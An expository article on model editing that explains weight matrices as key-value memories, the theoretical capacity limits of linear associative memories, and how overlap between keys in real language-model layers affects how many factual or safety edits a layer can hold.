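# How many targeted edits a neural network layer can hold

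## Weight edits as writes to a key-value memory

Model editing changes how a trained neural network responds to particular inputs. The editor alters some of the network's weights, the numbers set during training, and tries to leave its other behavior unchanged. Much of the work concerns facts in language models, but researchers have also applied it to safety, for instance to stop a model from reciting a private telephone number or drawing in a living artist's style. Several methods use a formula to compute the change to a weight matrix. They treat the matrix as a memory that returns a stored output when multiplied by the matching input. This memory has limited room, so anyone planning many edits needs to know how many one matrix can hold.

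### The matrix that an edit changes

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes a vector for each token, called the hidden state, through a stack of layers. In each layer, an attention block brings in information from other tokens, and a feed-forward block then processes each token's vector separately. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020) pointed out in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* that feed-forward blocks hold about two thirds of a transformer's parameters. In the plain version of the block, an input matrix expands the hidden state (from 1,024 numbers to 4,096 in the model they studied), and a nonlinear function sets many of the results to zero or near it. An output matrix W then converts the resulting vector into one that the model adds back to the hidden state. The input to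 W is the key, k, and the output is the value, v, so v = Wk.

Many newer models use a gated block with three matrices. *EVA* (Wang, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) edits models of this type for safety. In these blocks, the key is the element-by-element product of two separate projections of the hidden state. The last matrix, the "down projection", still only multiplies the key, so the editing formulas carry over unchanged.

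Geva and colleagues define a key more narrowly, as a single row of the input matrix. Its value is the corresponding row of the output matrix, so a layer with 4,096 hidden units has exactly 4,096 memories. They asked graduate students to examine the text that most strongly activated each of 160 sampled units, and the students found at least one recognizable pattern for every unit, such as text ending in a range of times. Work on closed-form editing mostly treats the whole pattern of activity across all the hidden units as the key, so one can't find the number of memories by counting hidden units.

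Image generators contain matrices that work in the same way. A text-to-image diffusion model such as Stable Diffusion starts from random noise and removes it step by step, guided by a prompt. The prompt influences the image through cross-attention layers, where two matrices project the embedding (the vector) of each text token. *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models* (Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues, 2023) edits both matrices. In attention, the outputs of these two matrices are called "keys" and "values". When either matrix is viewed as a memory, however, the text embedding is the key and the matrix's output is the value.

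### Editing by formula

Fine-tuning, the usual way to change a trained model, adjusts the model's weights in many small steps to reduce its error on a set of examples. Nothing in the procedure confines the change to one behavior. In a closed-form edit, the editor specifies a key and the value to return for it, and a formula gives the new weight matrix in one calculation.

*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) brought this approach to language models with a method called ROME (Rank-One Model Editing). For example, to make the model place the Space Needle in Paris, ROME first computes a key by running the model on the name "Space Needle" after a set of short random texts and averaging the activations at the name's last token. It then uses gradient descent to find a value, a vector that makes the model predict "Paris" when it replaces the block's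 output, with a penalty for changing the model's predictions about what the Space Needle is. The weights change only in the last step, when ROME applies the formula.

Meng and colleagues compared ROME with fine-tuning of a single layer in GPT-2 XL, using 7,500 false facts inserted one at a time. Both methods made the new answer more probable than the old one on essentially every edited prompt. On prompts about neighboring subjects, where the edit ought to change nothing, the correct answer was the more probable one in 78.1% of cases before any edit, 75.4% after a ROME edit and 40.4% after fine-tuning. A constrained form of fine-tuning raised that last figure to 70.3%, but its edits carried over to only 48.7% of rephrased prompts, compared with 96.4% for ROME.

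*Rewriting a Deep Generative Model* (2020), a forerunner of ROME, treated a convolutional layer of an image generator as a linear associative memory and changed one entry in it. It used numerical optimization, whereas ROME uses a formula. ROME edits one fact at a time, and Meng and colleagues presented it as a tool for studying how models store knowledge, without claiming that it suited large-scale use. They also noted that its edits work in only one direction. Changing the model's output about the Space Needle does not change its output about Seattle's iconic landmark, so altering both takes two edits.

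### Why one model may need many safety edits

Safety problems tend to involve many items that each need an edit. In *Private Memorization Editing*, Ruzzetti, Xompero and colleagues (2025) prompted GPT-J, an open model with six billion parameters, with the 200 tokens that preceded private items in its training data. The model completed them with 537 correct email addresses, 161 telephone numbers and 168 web addresses. Each item has its own prompt, so each needs its own key and value. The researchers mapped the keys to harmless placeholders, and total leaks across three prompt lengths fell from 2,655 to 5, although the paper's breakdown by length gives a starting total of 2,179. Their method spreads every edit over all the model's layers, so the result doesn't show how many edits one layer can hold.

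Defending against jailbreaks, prompts that trick a model into answering requests it should refuse, requires a shorter list of edits. Wang and colleagues write one pair for each harmful word, such as "hack" or "bomb", with a value that leads the model to refuse, and they add pairs as defenders discover new weaknesses. Their method extends *DELMAN* (2025), which raised the possibility that 20 to 30 words might cover most harmful requests. In four of the five language models they tested, the edits lowered the score on MT-Bench, a ten-point test of conversation, by between 0.34 and 0.58. In image generation, Gandikota and colleagues erased 100 artistic styles, debiased 35 professions and moderated nudity in a single edited model.

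The alternatives to editing also have drawbacks. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Norm Anchors Make Model Edits Last*, describe full retraining as prohibitively expensive and broad fine-tuning as liable to change unrelated behavior unpredictably. A filter on the output is cheap, but unlike an edit it is separate from the weights, and Gandikota and colleagues point out that users can easily switch it off when the code and weights are public.

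### How a matrix stores pairs

The idea of a matrix as a memory is much older than transformers. Kohonen's *Correlation Matrix Memories* and Anderson's *A Simple Neural Network Generating an Interactive Memory* both described it in 1972, Anderson's as a model of how one group of neurons might store associations in its connections to another. *Linear Transformers Are Secretly Fast Weight Programmers* (Schlag, Irie and Schmidhuber, 2021) traces it further back, to Karl Steinbuch's work in 1961 and an informal rule of Donald Hebb's from 1949.

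To store a pair, one multiplies every entry of the value by every entry of the key. The resulting table of products is a matrix, the outer product vkᵀ. To store many pairs, one adds up their outer products:

W = v₁k₁ᵀ + v₂k₂ᵀ + v₃k₃ᵀ + …

Multiplying W by a key reads the memory. For the key kⱼ the result is

Wkⱼ = |kⱼ|² vⱼ + the sum, over all other pairs i, of (kᵢ·kⱼ) vᵢ

where kᵢ·kⱼ is the dot product, which measures how far two keys overlap. If every key has length 1, the first term is exactly the stored value. The remaining terms are what Kohonen called crosstalk and Anderson called noise: every other value leaks into the output in proportion to the overlap of its key with kⱼ. Recall is perfect if all the keys are orthogonal, meaning that every dot product between two of them is zero.

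Training does not build a weight matrix from a list of pairs in this way. But Meng and colleagues observe that any matrix can act as a store for a set of keys, where the value stored for each key is the output the matrix already gives for it. ROME collects typical keys by running the model on Wikipedia text. These serve as preserved keys, whose outputs an edit should not change.

### What a write does to other keys

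Let W be the present matrix and v* the value that the editor would like it to return for k. Adding v*kᵀ would not do, because the old value is still there and the output would be a mixture of the two. The editor therefore first reads the old value, Wk, and takes the difference δ = v* − Wk. The plain rank-one write is

Δ = δkᵀ / |k|²

and the new matrix is W + Δ. Since kᵀk = |k|², multiplying Δ by k gives back exactly δ, and the new matrix returns v*. Schlag and colleagues use a learned version of this write inside their networks, and Liu and colleagues use the plain form to analyze long runs of edits. ROME's formula refines it by steering the change away from directions that are common among the preserved keys.

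The same multiplication shows the side effect. For any other key kⱼ the output changes by

Δkⱼ = δ (k·kⱼ) / |k|²

How far an edit moves a bystander memory's output depends only on the size of the correction and the geometry of the keys, not on the bystander's content. If the two keys are equally long, the bystander's output moves by a fraction of the correction equal to the cosine of the angle between them. If the bystander's key is much longer than the edit's key, the fraction can exceed 1, and the bystander's output then moves further than the edited output.

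For example, the keys A = (1, 0) and B = (0.6, 0.8) both have length 1, and their dot product is 0.6. A write for B therefore changes the output for A by 0.6 times the change intended for B. In this example, each value is a single number, so the matrix has one row. The memory starts empty, and the target outputs are 1 for A and −1 for B.

| Step | Matrix | Output for A | Output for B |
|---|---|---|---|
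| Write 1 for A | (1, 0) | 1 | 0.6 |
| Write −1 for B | (0.04, −1.28) | 0.04 | −1 |
| Write 1 for A again | (1, −1.28) | 1 | −0.424 |
| Solve for A and B together | (1, −2) | 1 | −1 |

The write for B had to change B's output by −1.6. It also changed A's output by 0.6 of that amount, −0.96, which nearly erased A's stored value. Repairing A then spoiled B. The last row meets both targets exactly, so the memory had room for both pairs, and the damage came from writing them one after the other. Kohonen and Ruohonen (1973) proved that a matrix can return every stored value perfectly if no key is a weighted sum of the others, and that otherwise the best it can do is a least-squares compromise. Here each key has only two numbers, so any third key is a weighted sum of A and B, and its output can't be set independently of theirs.

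The last row of the table is a small case of batch editing, in which the editor solves for many edits together and changes the weights once. In sequential editing, the editor applies each edit, or each batch, to a model that already contains the earlier ones. Deployment favors sequential editing because leaks and jailbreaks are discovered at different times. Tests of both methods now reach thousands of edits. *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (2026) covers single batches of up to 10,000 edits and sequences of up to 5,000. Tests also commonly combine the two methods, as in the 500 steps of 10 edits each in *Multiplicative Orthogonal Sequential Editing for Language Models* (2026). *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* (2026) describes a substantial performance gap between sequential and batch editing, and closes it with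 a sequential method that gives the same result as a batch if the keys and intended corrections stay fixed.

### What counts as a stored edit

The layer's output only has to be close enough to the intended value for the model to rank the right token first. Researchers therefore score edits by the model's answers, using three standard measures. Efficacy is the share of edits that work on the prompt they were written for. Generalization is the share that also work on rephrased prompts. Specificity is the share of related but unedited prompts on which the model still answers as it should.

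Generalization matters for safety because an attacker can choose the wording. Ruzzetti and colleagues also tested GRACE, a method that leaves the weights unchanged and retrieves a corrected activation when it recognizes a prompt. With the 200-token prompts used for the edits, GRACE cut the number of email addresses GPT-J leaked from 537 to 7. With only the last 50 tokens of the same contexts, the model still leaked 313 of 353 addresses, compared with one after the closed-form edits.

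Papers differ in what they count as a successful edit. On ZsRE, a set of factual questions, *MetaKE* (2026) requires the new answer to be the model's most probable answer. On CounterFact, a collection of false facts built by Meng and colleagues, *HiEdit* (2026) follows their looser rule, which only requires the new answer to be more probable than the old one. The looser rule can hide a severe failure. Liu and colleagues made a long sequence of edits to Llama 3 8B with MEMIT, ROME's successor for large numbers of facts. Efficacy at the end was 50.95% on CounterFact and 0.95% on ZsRE. The datasets differ, but the CounterFact figure probably doesn't indicate partial success. Specificity there was 49.05%, so the two figures add up to 100%, as they would if the model's preference between the two answers no longer depended on the prompt.

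Specificity is at least as hard to measure. *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?* (2026) identifies three versions of it in common use. Scores also depend on the test prompts. Fine-tuning lowered GPT-2 XL's specificity from 78.1% to 40.4% on neighboring subjects in CounterFact, but only from 24.2% to 23.2% on ZsRE. Meng and colleagues explain that the ZsRE prompts come from a very wide range of facts, while an edit is most likely to damage facts about closely related subjects. This fits the crosstalk formula if related subjects have overlapping keys.

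The capacity of a memory, the largest number of pairs it can hold, thus depends on the standard of recall required and the damage tolerated. Gandikota and colleagues erased artists from an image generator. After 50 erasures, its pictures matched their prompts as well as the original's did, but the picture for a given prompt and random seed had begun to change. After 100 the match was only slightly worse, and by 500 it had broken down. The limit would be around 50 artists if the pictures had to stay the same, but about 100 if they only had to be good and fit the prompt.

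## How many associations a linear memory can hold in theory

Capacity is easiest to calculate for a matrix that stores nothing yet and keys that point in random directions. Even then, it depends on what counts as correct recall. A matrix with 4,096 rows and columns can return 4,096 arbitrary values exactly, or its output can be used to pick the right answer from a list for about 628,000 keys. Below, d is the number of entries in each key and each value, n is the number of stored pairs, and log is the natural logarithm.

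### Returning exact values

The strictest standard requires Wkᵢ = vᵢ for every pair, whatever the values are. Each row of W must then satisfy n linear equations, one for each key, using d weights. Kohonen and Ruohonen's condition for perfect recall is that the keys are linearly independent, meaning that no key is a weighted sum of the others. At most d keys can meet this condition, so W can hold at most d pairs. The length of the values doesn't change this limit, because each extra entry adds a row to W with its own d weights and n equations.

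Random keys are almost certain to be linearly independent up to this ceiling, but they are only roughly orthogonal, so a plain sum of outer products will not reach it. Two random keys of length 1 typically have a dot product of about 1/√d in size, or 1/64 when d is 4,096. To get exact values, the editor has to solve for all the pairs together.

The solution also requires larger weight changes as the memory fills. A write that leaves the earlier pairs untouched can use only the part of the new key that no weighted sum of the old keys can reproduce. For random keys of length 1, that part is about 0.71 long when the memory is half full. For the last of 4,096 keys it is about 1/64, so the same correction to the output takes a weight change about 64 times as large as it would in an empty matrix. An editor who needs exact values therefore has good reason to store far fewer than d pairs.

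### Choosing the right answer from a list

A language model can give the right answer without exact values. Its last step scores each token in the vocabulary by taking the dot product of the final hidden state with that token's vector, and the token with the highest score is the most probable. Capacity theory uses the same kind of scoring. For a key kᵢ, each candidate value vⱼ in a fixed list gets the score vⱼ·(Wkᵢ). Under this standard, called top-1 retrieval, a pair counts as stored if the right candidate, vᵢ, has the highest score.

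The relaxation raises the capacity from around d to nearly d². Nichani, Lee and Bietti (2024) proved in *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories* that, with random keys and values, the plain sum of outer products almost certainly stores all n pairs if d² is larger than n by a factor of some power of log n. Requiring orthogonal keys would lower the capacity, because a d-dimensional space has room for only d of them. Far more keys fit if they may overlap slightly, and top-1 retrieval tolerates the resulting crosstalk.

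Two groups working independently found the exact limit in 2026. Barnfield, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Sharp Capacity Thresholds in Linear Associative Memory*, and Giorlandino, Goldt and Maillard (2026), in *Factual recall in linear associative memories*, both put the threshold for the best possible matrix at

n log n / d² = 1/2

The quantity on the left is the load. When d is very large, a matrix that picks the right answer for every key almost certainly exists if the load is below 1/2, and almost certainly does not if the load is above 1/2. For the plain sum of outer products, the threshold is 1/8. These results assume that the entries of all keys and values are independent draws from a normal distribution, and that each key has its own answer, so the list has n candidates.

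That last assumption matters for safety edits. Nichani and colleagues warn that the capacity of a linear memory may be as low as d when keys share answers. The extreme case is a list with only two answers, v₁ and v₂. The memory then picks v₁ for a key k if (v₁ − v₂)·(Wk) is positive, and v₂ if it is negative. This expression is the dot product of k with a single vector of d numbers, so the decision uses only d combinations of the matrix's d² weights. Edits that send many harmful words to one refusal are more like this case than like a list of separate facts.

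### Where the logarithm comes from

The crosstalk formula explains most of the result. In a plain sum whose keys and values have length close to 1, the right answer scores about 1. Each of the other stored pairs adds to a wrong candidate's score an amount equal to the overlap of two keys times the overlap of two values. Each overlap is about 1/√d, so each contribution is about 1/d, with a random sign. The sum of n such contributions is roughly normal, with mean zero and standard deviation √n/d.

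To beat one typical competitor, the right answer would only need n to be small compared with d². But it has to beat the strongest of n − 1 competitors, and the largest of n draws from a normal distribution lies about √(2 log n) standard deviations above the mean. The strongest competitor catches up with the right answer when

(√n/d) · √(2 log n) = 1, or d² = 2n log n

which is a load of 1/2. With d = 4,096 and n = 628,000, the standard deviation is 0.19. The strongest competitor stands about 5.2 standard deviations above zero, at a score of 1.

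Giorlandino and colleagues reach the same scaling by counting. A random matrix gives the right answer for one key with probability 1/n. If the keys were independent, it would be right for all n with probability 1/nⁿ, or e^(−n log n). The d² adjustable weights have to compensate for such a low probability, so the limit should come where n log n is proportional to d².

Information theory sets the same kind of limit. Nichani and colleagues proved that recording one of M possible answers for each of N keys takes at least N log₂ M bits, however the learner stores them. By this measure, the best matrix holds about 0.72 bits per weight at its threshold and the plain sum about 0.18. A better storage rule can improve the constant in front of n log n but can't remove the logarithm.

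### How the best matrix beats the plain sum

In a plain sum, the right answer's score is also noisy, with the same standard deviation as its competitors' scores. Most keys are unaffected, but among n keys, the lowest right-answer score is about √(2 log n) standard deviations below 1. The strongest competitor for that key scores about the same distance above zero, as it does for any other key, so the two scores meet at 1/2 instead of 1. Keeping them apart requires halving the noise, which reduces the maximum n log n by a factor of four, from d²/2 to d²/8.

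Barnfield and colleagues proved that the plain sum succeeds on every key below a load of 1/8, and they state that no analysis can improve this constant. Failures are rare just above that load. With d = 4,096 and 400,000 pairs, more than twice the plain sum's limit, the plain sum gives the wrong answer for roughly 4% of keys by the same normal approximation, so an editor who can accept some failures may not need a better matrix.

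To show that a load of nearly 1/2 is possible, Barnfield and colleagues start from the plain sum and repair it:

1. They reserve a block of the coordinates of every key and value, and store all n pairs in the remaining coordinates as a plain sum.
2. They list the keys whose right answer loses, or wins by less than a set margin.
3. In the reserved block, they add one more outer product for each listed key, with a weight that depends on how far its margin falls short.

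Only a small share of keys need repair, so the extra outer products add little crosstalk. The construction is useful for the proof but not practical, because the reserved block takes up a fraction 1/(log n)^(1/8) of the coordinates. This fraction shrinks to zero as n grows, but so slowly that it is still 72% at n = 628,000.

Giorlandino and colleagues trained matrices with cross-entropy, the usual loss for predicting one item from a list, and plotted the scores for d = 150 at loads of 0.2, 0.5 and 1.2. The wrong answers' scores stayed normally distributed, much as in a plain sum. The right answers' scores moved into the upper tail, and their spread grew markedly only once the load passed capacity. According to the theory, below capacity these scores concentrate just above the score of the highest-scoring wrong answer. A plain sum scores the right answer much higher than necessary for many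 keys and too low for a few, whereas the optimal matrix gives it about the same score for nearly all keys.

One practical advantage of the plain sum is that a pair can be added or removed by adding or subtracting a single outer product, without looking at the other pairs. The optimal matrix depends on all the pairs at once, and the range of matrices that can store them all shrinks as the memory fills. Giorlandino and colleagues calculate that near capacity, any two matrices that store all the pairs must be almost the same apart from overall scale.

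### What the proofs cover

The capacity is hard to calculate because all the keys share one list of candidates, which makes the n(n − 1) comparisons between right and wrong answers depend on one another. Giorlandino and colleagues instead analyzed a "decoupled" model, in which each key has its own independent list of competitors. They calculated that its capacity is 1/2 using the replica method, a technique from statistical physics that usually gives correct answers but does not prove them. In simulations, the decoupled and original models had indistinguishable accuracy at every size they could test.

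Barnfield and colleagues had conjectured the same value in an early version of their paper, and in August 2026 they published a proof for the original problem. The repaired plain sum shows that loads below 1/2 are possible. Showing that nothing works above 1/2 takes a different argument, because it has to rule out every matrix, including any computed with full knowledge of the keys and values. For the right answer i to beat a competitor j, W must satisfy

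(vᵢ − vⱼ) · (Wkᵢ) > 0

Suppose there are positive weights for which the weighted sum of these left-hand sides is zero for every W. Then no W can make all of them positive, since their weighted sum would also be positive. Barnfield and colleagues prove that such weights almost certainly exist above the threshold. Giorlandino and colleagues have since proved that the decoupled model also has a threshold of 1/2, so the two models have the same capacity for square matrices of full rank.

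Less is settled for matrices of limited rank. The rank of a matrix is the number of independent directions its outputs can take. It is limited when a network passes a vector through a narrower layer on the way, as an attention head does. If the narrow layer has fd units, where f is between 0 and 1, the combined matrix has a rank of at most fd. Giorlandino and colleagues find that the threshold for n log n / d² is then

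½ ∫ σ² ρ(σ) dσ, with ρ(σ) = √(4 − σ²) / π

Here ρ is the distribution of the singular values of a large random matrix, which run from 0 to 2 and measure how strongly the matrix stretches different directions. The integral covers only the largest fraction f of them, so the threshold is half the share of the total squared stretch that lies in those directions. Giorlandino and colleagues give values of about 0.31, 0.46 and 0.50 for rank fractions of 0.25, 0.5 and 1, although evaluating the formula directly gives 0.45 for a rank fraction of 0.5. A matrix with a quarter of the full rank can hold more than 60% of the full-rank load, because the weakest directions contribute little.

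For the decoupled model, they proved that a matrix of the given rank can reach these thresholds and that none can exceed them. For the original problem, they proved only that such a matrix can reach the threshold, and nobody has proved that none can exceed it. The impossibility argument of Barnfield and colleagues can't include the rank limit, and the impossibility argument for limited rank depends on the decoupled model's separate lists.

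### Ranking near the top

Later layers of a network process a memory's output further, so it may be enough for the right answer to rank near the top of the list. Barnfield and colleagues study this looser standard, which they call listwise retrieval. Their test requires the right answer to score higher than the average of its k strongest competitors, where k is a fixed fraction r of the list. Any answer that passes must be among the top k, because it outscores at least one of those k competitors. They use the average because a direct condition on rank would make the problem much harder to optimize.

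With r held fixed, the logarithm disappears and capacity becomes proportional to d². The critical load is now a value of n/d²:

α(r) = 1 / [(1 + t²) Φ(t) + t φ(t)], where t = φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − r)) / r

Here φ and Φ are the density and cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, so t is the average of the top fraction r of draws from it. For r = 1%, t is 2.67 and the critical load is 0.123.

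Suppose the right answer's score would otherwise be a random draw, like any competitor's. The matrix has to raise it to t whenever it falls short, and the expression in square brackets is the average squared increase. The total over all n keys can't exceed d². In top-1 retrieval, the score must reach about √(2 log n), so the average squared increase is about 2 log n. Setting the total equal to d² gives n · 2 log n = d², the earlier threshold. This link is only heuristic, and Barnfield and colleagues leave open how one regime turns into the other as r shrinks toward zero.

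This guarantee is weaker than the top-1 theorem, which covers every key, because it covers all but a vanishing fraction of them. With two million candidates, the top 1% also contains about 20,000 answers. The test is somewhat stricter than that, since at the critical load the theory places nearly every right answer in the top 0.4%, but about 8,000 wrong answers can still rank above the right one. A memory this full could narrow the possibilities for later layers, but it could not by itself make a model produce a particular placeholder instead of a telephone number.

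### The figures for a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096

A matrix of this size has 16,777,216 weights. The table applies each threshold to it.

| Standard of recall | Limit | Pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Exact values | n = d | 4,096 |
| Right answer first, plain sum | n log n = d²/8 | about 174,000 |
| Right answer first, best matrix of rank 1,024 | n log n = 0.31d² | about 400,000 |
| Right answer first, best matrix | n log n = d²/2 | about 628,000 |
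| Right answer above the average of the top 1% | n = 0.123d² | about 2,070,000 |

The last figure depends strongly on the chosen fraction. It falls to about 1.4 million for the top 0.1% and rises to about 4.1 million for the top 10%.

The top-1 figures come from formulas for infinitely large d, and real matrices approach those formulas very slowly. Giorlandino and colleagues trained matrices with d up to 512 and found that they stored more pairs than the formula predicts. Barnfield and colleagues conjecture a more precise version of the threshold,

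d² = n (2 log n − 3 log log n)

plus smaller terms. The correction comes from a simplified model in which all the comparisons are independent. In their simulations at seven values of d, the coefficient of the log log n term came out at −2.97, very close to the predicted −3. If the conjecture holds and the smaller terms are negligible, the best matrix with d = 4,096 could store about 861,000 pairs, 37% more than the table gives. The load at the threshold would be 0.70 instead of 0.5, and even with a trillion pairs it would still be 0.61. The formula for listwise retrieval seems to become accurate much sooner, as simulations with d = 400 already follow it closely.

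The matrices that editors change are often not square. In the model that Geva and colleagues studied, the keys had 4,096 entries and the values 1,024. The limit for exact recall depends only on the length of the keys, so it stays at 4,096. The proofs cover only square matrices, but the crosstalk estimate for top-1 retrieval still works if the number of weights replaces d². A matrix of this shape has a quarter as many weights as a square one with d = 4,096, and its limit would be about 174,000 pairs.

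### Why the Hopfield network holds far fewer

Papers on neural memory often give a much smaller capacity, 0.14d, which is 573 for d = 4,096. This figure applies to the Hopfield network, in which d neurons feed back into one another until they settle into a stored pattern. *On the Maximum Storage Capacity of the Hopfield Model* (Folli, Leonetti and Ruocco, 2017) describes how retrieval errors diverge once the patterns exceed about 14% of the network's size. The capacity is smaller because the network has to reproduce all d bits of a pattern instead of picking one item from a list. Each pattern therefore places d conditions on roughly d² weights, so the number of patterns can grow only in proportion to d. This is true of any learning rule when the patterns are random and dense, and *Robust Exponential Memory in Hopfield Networks* gives an upper limit of 2d. The figure of 0.14d also allows a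 small share of wrong bits. For recall without errors, the capacity falls to d/(2 log d), or about 246, according to the formula in *Dense Associative Memory for Pattern Recognition* (Krotov and Hopfield, 2016).

### From an empty matrix to a trained layer

These figures assume random keys, so they can't be read as the number of edits a trained layer can hold. The keys in a trained layer are correlated, and the editor has to measure how strongly. Giorlandino and colleagues note that if the keys come from a normal distribution with any full-rank pattern of correlations, the best matrix has the same capacity as in the uncorrelated case, because a change of coordinates removes the correlations. The plain sum doesn't make this adjustment. The keys of a real layer also may not follow a normal distribution, and Barnfield and colleagues list other kinds of keys and values among their open questions.

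Top-1 retrieval also doesn't account for variation in the prompt. Near the threshold, even the best matrix scores the right answer only slightly above the others, so the slightly different key produced by a rephrased prompt can change the top answer. An edit that has to generalize needs a larger margin, which reduces the number of pairs the matrix can hold. The size of the reduction depends on how far rephrasing moves the key, which the capacity theorems do not cover.

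The theory also ignores the size of the output, since doubling every weight doubles every score and leaves the highest-scoring answer unchanged. Size matters in a transformer because the layer's output is added to contributions from other layers in the hidden state. ROME and similar methods therefore write a particular vector at its full size, which is closer to exact recall than to choosing from a list. For these methods, the relevant limit at d = 4,096 is nearer to 4,096 associations than to 628,000.

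Even that number assumes an empty matrix. In a trained layer, the preserved keys use some of the capacity. An edit Δ leaves the output for a preserved key k unchanged only if Δk = 0. If p preserved keys are linearly independent, the layer can store at most d − p further pairs without affecting them. For example, a layer with d = 4,096 and 3,000 such keys could hold at most 1,096 edits. Once p reaches d, the only Δ that leaves all the preserved outputs unchanged is zero.

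Ordinary text can easily produce 4,096 linearly independent keys in a layer, so preserving the output for every key exactly may leave no room for even one edit. In practice, editing methods allow small changes to the preserved outputs and write mainly in directions that the preserved keys use little. The number of edits that fit then depends on how much real keys overlap and on crosstalk, which grows roughly with the square root of the number of edits when the edits are unrelated.

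## Measuring how much the keys of a real layer overlap

An editor can estimate crosstalk before changing any weights, because the keys depend only on the model and the prompts. Some researchers have found the keys of different subjects to be almost orthogonal, while others have found enough overlap to blame it for the failure of long runs of edits. They looked at different layers and keys, and measured overlap in different ways.

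### What to compute before editing

The cosines between the keys of the planned edits predict how much the edits will disturb one another. For comparison, random keys with d entries would have cosines of about 1/√d, or about 0.01 for Llama-2 7B, where d is 11,008.

The key covariance, C, is the average of kkᵀ over keys from ordinary text. Its eigenvalues, together called its spectrum, give the average squared size of the keys along each of d perpendicular directions. If a few eigenvalues are much larger than the rest, the keys lie mostly along a few directions, and an edit can use the others with little effect on the layer's output for ordinary text.

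Overlap between the planned edits and the preserved keys predicts the loss of specificity. *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* uses the cosine between two keys at the edited layer to study how much an edit affects a neighboring fact. The effect did not rise steadily with the cosine, so a high cosine helps identify neighbors worth testing but doesn't predict the exact damage.

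### Raw and whitened overlap

The raw cosine gives the right crosstalk only for a plain write. ROME and its successors use C to steer the change away from common directions, so they need a different measure, which Hu, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge in Superposition*, derived from ROME's formula. When ROME corrects the output for kᵢ by δᵢ, the output for kⱼ moves by p(kᵢ, kⱼ) δᵢ, where

p(kᵢ, kⱼ) = kᵢᵀC⁻¹kⱼ / kᵢᵀC⁻¹kᵢ

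This is the overlap between the two keys after whitening, which rescales the directions so that ordinary keys have the same average size in each. These disturbances add up over a run of edits, since each edit disturbs all the earlier ones and only the last is left undisturbed.

Whitening can greatly change the measured overlap between keys. Suppose keys have two entries, and C has 100 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so ordinary keys are about ten times as large in the first direction as in the second. The editor writes a correction for the key (10, 1).

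| Key | Share of the correction, plain write | Share of the correction, ROME's write |
|---|---|---|
| (10, 1), the edited prompt | 1 | 1 |
| (10, −1), another fact | 0.98 | 0 |
| (10, 0), a rephrased prompt | 0.99 | 0.5 |

A plain write would also apply nearly the whole correction to the other fact. ROME's write leaves that fact alone, but it applies only half the correction to the rephrased prompt, even though that prompt's raw cosine with the edited prompt is 0.995. This happens because the rescaling that separates facts also magnifies small differences between phrasings.

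Liu, Si and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Covariance Trap*, found this effect in Qwen2.5-7B, an open language model. Keys from statements, questions and instructions about the same fact had average cosines between 0.88 and 0.92. After an edit that used C, the change in the layer's output still differed between phrasings by an average of 26.1 (the length of the difference vector). Replacing C with the identity matrix, which treats all directions alike, reduced this to 17.4.

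### Whether different subjects have orthogonal keys

In *How Linearly Associative Are Memories in Large Language Models?*, Gupta, Sindhu and Anumanchipalli (2025) measured the angles between raw keys in GPT-2 XL, Pythia and Llama-2 7B. Keys of randomly chosen tokens were relatively close to orthogonal. Keys at subject tokens, which editing methods use to change facts, were significantly less so.

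Liu, Si and colleagues reached nearly the opposite conclusion about subjects. In 200 samples from a dataset of facts that share subjects, keys of different subjects had an average cosine of 0.04. They argue that C is redundant because, even without C, an edit would barely affect other subjects.

Hu and colleagues examined 128 facts in eleven models from the GPT-2, GPT-J, Pythia and Llama families and found some whitened overlap in every layer of every model. Most values of p were close to zero, but a long tail of pairs overlapped much more. They attribute the overlap to superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions by giving them nearly orthogonal directions. They also compared raw and whitened angles in the last layer of Llama-3 8B and Llama-3.1 8B.

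| Study | Keys | Measure | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gupta and colleagues | Random tokens and subject tokens | Raw angles | Subjects significantly less orthogonal than random tokens |
| Liu, Si and colleagues | Different subjects, Qwen2.5-7B | Raw cosine | Average of 0.04 |
| Hu and colleagues | 128 subjects, last layer of two Llama models | Raw angles | No tendency toward 90 degrees |
| Hu and colleagues | The same keys | Whitened angles | Mostly near 90 degrees, with a long tail |

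The results of Gupta and colleagues and of Liu, Si and colleagues are partly compatible. An average cosine of 0.04 is small, but keys in Qwen2.5-7B have 18,944 entries, and random keys of that length would have cosines of about 0.007. The keys of different subjects can therefore be almost orthogonal and still overlap several times as much as random directions. An average also does not show the spread, because positive and negative cosines cancel and a few closely related pairs barely change it.

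The raw measurements of Liu, Si and colleagues and of Hu and colleagues conflict more directly. The choice of model probably doesn't explain the conflict, since Liu, Si and colleagues report a similar pattern in the instruction-tuned version of Llama-3.1 8B. The choice of layer is a more likely explanation. Editors usually change early or middle layers, while Hu and colleagues compared raw angles only in the last layer. Their whitened measurements also show more overlap in later layers. Measuring one set of subjects at every layer, both raw and whitened, would resolve the conflict. Until then, anyone editing a layer has to measure the overlap in that layer.

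Even an overlap of 0.04 matters for safety edits. Suppose every pair of keys had exactly this cosine, and plain writes mapped harmful words, one after another, to the same refusal value. Each write would move every other output 4% of the remaining distance toward refusal. After 25 writes, the output for an unedited prompt would have moved 64% of the way to refusal. Whitening with C largely removes an overlap that all keys share, so C is useful in this case. The argument for dropping it is based on edits to one subject at a time.

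Hu and colleagues also listed the pairs with the largest overlaps in the first layer. In GPT-J, seven pairs had a p of 1.00, including the poet Vladimir Mayakovsky with the dissident Vladimir Bukovsky, and Windows 8.1 with Mac OS X 10.1. The next-highest pair had a p of only 0.13. A shared last token seems a simpler explanation for the high values than the related meanings Hu and colleagues cite. In all seven pairs, both names end in the same letters or digits, and the researchers took each key at the subject's last token. GPT-J's first feed-forward block reads that token before attention has added any context, so two names with the same last token have the same key. These collisions are therefore weak evidence about overlap in the later layers that editors usually change.

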